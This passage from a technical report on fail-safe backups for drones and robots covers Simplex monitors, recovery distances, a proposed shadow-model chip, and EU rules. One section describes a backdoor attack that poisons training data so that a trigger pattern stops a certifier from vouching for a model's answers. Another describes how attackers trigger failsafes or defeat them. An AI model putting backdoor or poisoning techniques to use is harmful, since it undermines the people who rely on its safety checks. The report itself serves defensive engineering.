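The accuracy loss grows when there is less room for backups. In a simulation of 100 servers with 10% of their capacity free, FailLite still recovered all 640 applications, but they lost an average of 4.52% of their accuracy. Full-size backups recovered 50.5% of the applications when all backups were warm and 79.8% when all were cold.

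Wu and colleagues designed FailLite for servers that crash or become unreachable, and they exclude attacks by hostile clients. An overloaded server might keep sending its signal on time while requests queue for seconds, so FailLite wouldn't react. If it did switch, it would tell the clients where to find the backup, and attackers among them could then overload the backup too.

### Handing control to a simpler program

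A smaller detector helps the drone continue its search, but engineers can't easily prove that any neural network will fly it safely. The Simplex architecture backs up a complex controller with one that is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system and gives control to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the complex controller can be a neural network, ordinary software or a human pilot. Engineers then concentrate on verifying the simple controller and the decision module.

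The simple controller must still be able to keep the system safe when it takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in which it can do so "recoverable". A drone flying at 15 metres a second towards a wall one metre away hasn't hit anything yet, but its state isn't recoverable because no controller can stop it in time. The decision module has to switch earlier, with a margin for how much the state can change before the next check.

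For a drone flying towards a wall, the distance needed is

*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time for detection and switching, and *a* how hard the simple controller can brake. At 15 metres a second (54 km/h), 200 ms for detection and switching costs 3 metres. Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 22.5 metres, so the process has to begin at least 25.5 metres from the wall. The table compares this with a drone that has to wait for a FailLite backup before it can brake.

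| Delay | Time (ms) | Distance before braking (m) | Total distance (m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection and switching in the example | 200 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| FailLite's average, with detection | 240 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| FailLite's slow recovery from disk, with detection | 1,381 | 20.7 | 43.2 |

Flying more slowly helps a lot because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 30 km/h, the search drone would need only 8.6 metres in the first case.

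For most systems, the recoverable states are harder to calculate. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex on a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path curves, so they calculated the recoverable states in advance for different curves.

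While the robot drives, the decision module predicts where the complex controller's next command would take it. It allows the command if at least one of several backup controllers could recover from there. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup that passed the previous check. This kept the robot safe from faults the team injected and from mistakes by a machine-learning controller.

On an Intel Core i7, the check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands. A drone's smaller processor would probably take longer. The designer has to allow for the worst case, which here was almost 150 times the average.

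The guarantee also depends on how well the equations describe the robot. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting one command ahead was enough. The team needed a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the module should predict on a real robot.

Chen and colleagues built Simplex into the Raspberry Pi quadcopter described earlier. Its monitor switches to the simple controller if motor commands from the complex one stop arriving on time, or if the drone's tilt or heading is too far from its target. In one flight, they shut down the complex controller, and the missing commands triggered the switch. In another, a program flooded the flight software with network packets. The drone flew in growing circles until its tilt or heading error triggered the switch, and then it recovered. Both flights took place indoors, with a motion-capture system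 supplying the drone's position.

Some designs mix the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. This gives smoother movement, but Jäger and colleagues point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, an equal mix sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

### A second chip for the backup

The 3D Guard-Layer, which Kurshan and colleagues proposed in November 2025, would put the backup on a second layer of silicon attached to the main AI chip. "Shadow" models on this layer would run alongside the main models and check their behaviour, in some versions using data from spare sensors. Hardware monitors would measure heat, power and activity, since a denial-of-service flood or malware can make part of the chip unusually busy. If the system detected an attack, a software agent would replace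 the main model with a shadow model.

A separate layer makes sense because a backup on the main processor can slow down along with the model it should replace. But Kurshan and colleagues didn't test a working system. They outline the software agents in pseudocode and give no detection rate, false-alarm rate, switching time or accuracy for the shadow models. They argue that the design would respond faster than a cloud-based defence and make the system more reliable, but they measured neither benefit. They also don't estimate how much power the shadow models would use, which matters for battery-powered devices.

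Their figures for chip area and the hardware costs given earlier are also estimates. They estimate that 100,000 vertical connections between the layers would take up at most 0.47% of the main chip, and three of the four layouts avoid using this area. The estimate appears to count only the connections, which are 3 micrometres wide. At the stated spacing of 10 micrometres, the whole grid would cover 10 square millimetres, or nearly 7% of the smallest chip they list, though other circuits could use some of the space between connections.

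The two layers would also be very close together, so heat from an overloaded main chip could slow the shadow models. The layers might also share memory or a power supply. A prototype would have to show that the shadow models keep meeting their deadlines while the main chip is under attack.

### Backups that attackers trigger

If a drone lands whenever its monitor raises an alarm, an attacker can end the search by setting off the alarm. At the rates given earlier, false alarms would also end many flights early.

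*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows how an attacker can force a system to use its backup. The attack targets certifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input would change the model's answer. If the certifier can't prove this, the system discards the answer and uses a backup, such as a human operator.

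One attack tampers with a model's training so that a particular pattern in a picture prevents a certifier from guaranteeing the model's answer. Pictures without the pattern work normally, so the tampering is hard to find in ordinary tests. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of answers the certifier could guarantee by up to 95 percentage points.

Suppose the certifier normally guarantees its answers for 97% of pictures and a human operator handles the other 3%. If every picture contained the pattern and the guaranteed share fell by 95 points, the operator would have to handle 98% of pictures, almost 33 times as many as usual. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing defences against this kind of tampering, but the adapted defences had little or no effect.

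A backup can also fail to start, or start too late. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) tested a drone's built-in failsafe in emulated flights. When the flight controller stopped receiving sensor data, the failsafe never triggered and the drone always crashed. When random values replaced the real readings, the failsafe triggered in 27% of cases, but the drone still crashed in all of them. The failsafe took an average of 1.76 seconds to trigger, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel about 26 metres.

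### Backups on the same processor

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the simple controller and decision module both run in every control cycle. An operating system crash can stop both at once.

An overload can make the backup fail even if the operating system keeps running. In the memory attack described earlier, Chen and colleagues' quadcopter crashed even though its simple controller had protected processor cores. Smaller models and early exits have the same weakness if they run on the overloaded board. A simple controller on its own microcontroller would not have to compete for the processor and memory, but it would still need working motion sensors.

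### When to return to normal operation

If a random jammer blocks the link for one second in every two, a drone that switches as soon as the link drops or returns will keep alternating between its server and its own detector. Rapid switching between controllers is worse because it makes the machine move unevenly. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem, called chattering, in systems that correct individual commands near a safety limit. Chattering can also wear out motors and other moving parts.

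The usual solution is to make it harder to return to normal operation than to leave it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum wait so that the simple controller has time to stabilise the robot before the complex one takes over again.

Jäger and colleagues instead wait until the robot is close enough to its path and pointing in nearly the right direction. They combine these two errors into a score, *V*, and return control when

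*V* ≤ *α* · *c*

Here *c* marks the edge of a region in which the simple controller is certain to bring the robot back to its path, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that adds a margin. Because *V* grows with the square of the errors, setting *α* to 0.5 means the errors must fall to about 71% (√0.5) of their size at the edge.

A drone could apply the same idea to its server by sending occasional test pictures and waiting for five seconds of prompt replies before relying on the server again. The random jammer would then keep the drone on its own detector, which is less accurate but works continuously. But an attacker could keep the drone off the server by jamming the link for only 0.2 seconds in every five, or 4% of the time. A long wait is reasonable when the backup works nearly as well as the server, but it delays the drone's work when the backup can only hover.

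### When stopping is dangerous

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and says a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

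Police said nobody was hurt and passengers could get out safely, according to Reuters, but a traffic officer said some were hesitant to leave. Police were still investigating the cause the next day, and these reports don't mention an attack.

Stopping may be the right choice for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars that stop at once can block a city's roads, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. On an expressway, pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane. The emergency system then has to steer as well as brake, so it needs enough working sensors and computing power for several more seconds of driving.

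Stopping is harder in the air because a quadcopter uses its battery even when it hovers, and most fixed-wing drones can't hover at all. If the search drone lands immediately, it may come down in a lake or on a road. Flying home is often better, but it takes power and a reliable position. A drone that searches up to 5 kilometres from its base at 30 km/h has to keep at least ten minutes of battery life for the return flight, plus a reserve for wind.

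### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to cope with errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. It also requires protection against attackers who try to change a system's performance, but it doesn't mention denial of service by name. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed these duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Data Protection Report (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that connect to a device or network, requires manufacturers to protect a product's essential functions, including from denial-of-service attacks and after an incident. Under the act as adopted in 2024, manufacturers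 have had to report severe security incidents since September 11, 2026, and the Annex I requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Both laws leave most cars and certified aircraft to separate safety rules, and neither sets a maximum time for switching to a backup.
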